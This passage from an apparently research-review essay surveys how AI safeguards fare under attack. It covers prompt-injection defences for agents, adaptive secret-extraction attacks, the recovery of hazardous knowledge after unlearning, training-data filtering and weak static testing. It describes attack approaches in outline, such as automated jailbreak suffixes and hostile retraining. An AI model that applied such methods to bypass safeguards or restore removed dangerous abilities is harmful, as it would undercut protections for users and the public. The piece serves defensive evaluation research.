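The scoring is also a poor fit for CaMeL and Progent, which are designed to stop harmful actions by agents that have already been fooled. An agent counted as compromised if the injection changed what it did or decided to do, even if the injection didn't achieve the attacker's goal. If an agent tried to upload a password file and the software blocked it, the attack could still count as successful.

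A check outside the model has held up against a persistent adaptive attacker in at least one narrow setting. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking program that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds, adapting to each response. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But it is much easier for software to search for a known password than to determine whether a payment is what the user wanted.

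On this evidence, limiting what agents can do is a sound response to the failure of filters. But it hasn't yet produced a defense that is both secure and convenient for open-ended work, and nobody has tested CaMeL or Progent as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the older defenses.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning methods alter a finished model so it can no longer answer questions about a subject such as dangerous biology. Unlearning matters most for models that anyone can download, because their users can remove any filter the developer adds. Nasr and colleagues list six studies from 2024 among the attacks that have broken unlearning.

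In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous abilities a leading method had supposedly removed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). The methods had mostly left the knowledge in the model but made it harder to reach.

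Deleting knowledge from a finished model is hard partly because it is unclear what to delete. Rando and colleagues point out that a model's training data may span nearly the whole internet, with similar or identical content in many places. Attackers who have the model's files also have a big advantage, because they can change the model itself and don't care if this damages its other abilities as long as they get the information they want.

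*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology from the start by filtering text about it out of the training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. The models withstood attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

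The researchers gave the failure of earlier methods as a reason for the study, noting that safeguards added after training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. This is stronger evidence than timing alone that the negative results influenced the new approach. It doesn't show how many companies changed their practices, because most disclose little about their training data and a company may filter it for other reasons.

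Filtering also has limits that unlearning was supposed to avoid. A developer can't use it on an existing model, and has to decide what is dangerous before an expensive training run. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't already have the information.

### The return to static tests

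By about 2020, researchers working on image classifiers had learned to test defenses with adaptive attacks, though they often did it badly. Much of the later work on language models went back to testing defenses against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite eight examples from 2023 to 2025, including work by Meta and xAI, and call the state of adaptive testing "strictly *worse*" than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

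They attribute this partly to the lack of a good automatic attack. For images, a simple program that follows the gradient usually finds weaknesses better than a person can. Text is harder to search because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. One well-known attack program takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a suffix of about 20 tokens. Reusing a list of old jailbreaks takes almost no effort by comparison. Skilled people still often do better than the program by trial and error.

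Grading is also harder, and Rando and colleagues describe how using a language model as the judge can produce a perfect score by accident. If a defense blocks every answer that a certain model labels harmful, and the tester uses the same model to grade, no answer that gets through will be graded as harmful. The defense could miss many harmful answers and still appear to stop every attack.

Researchers have changed how they defend agents against prompt injection faster than they have changed how they test those defenses. Narisetty and colleagues note that the designers of the newer defenses reported most of their results on fixed benchmarks, though Progent's designers also tried some adaptive attacks. Li, Chang and Nguyen and their colleagues tested defenses with harder tasks or a wider range of attacks, but didn't design attacks to beat each defense.

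### Why some results had more effect

Published failures seem much more likely to change practice when a better option is available. Linear probes took less compute than SAEs and worked better, so the DeepMind team lost little by moving away from SAEs. Companies that wanted to limit their agents could borrow permissions and approval steps from ordinary computer security. Researchers who doubted unlearning could filter the data for their next model. By contrast, artists who use Glaze still have no good substitute that lets them show their work online.

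Adaptive testing is also available, but it takes more effort, and authors who use it can look worse than competitors who don't. The DeepMind team did not face this disadvantage when it gave up sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

It also helps when researchers inside an organization find the failure themselves, but this isn't always enough. The DeepMind team could act on its own results without first persuading anyone else to accept them. The re-test of twelve defenses had authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, yet Microsoft researchers were still co-writing studies based on fixed attacks a year later. OpenAI's statements also refer mainly to attacks on its own products. A company can more easily dismiss an attack on a laboratory defense as irrelevant to its business than an attack that works on its own assistant.

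With so few cases, it's impossible to separate these influences, and cases in which something changed are easier to notice than those in which nothing did. But critics can help address the lack of alternatives by testing possible replacements too. Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes in the same experiment, so readers learned that SAEs had done badly and that they could use linear probes instead. Nasr and colleagues understandably left out defenses that plan an agent's actions in advance, so readers learned that twelve defenses had failed but not whether the most promising replacement would hold up against the same attackers.
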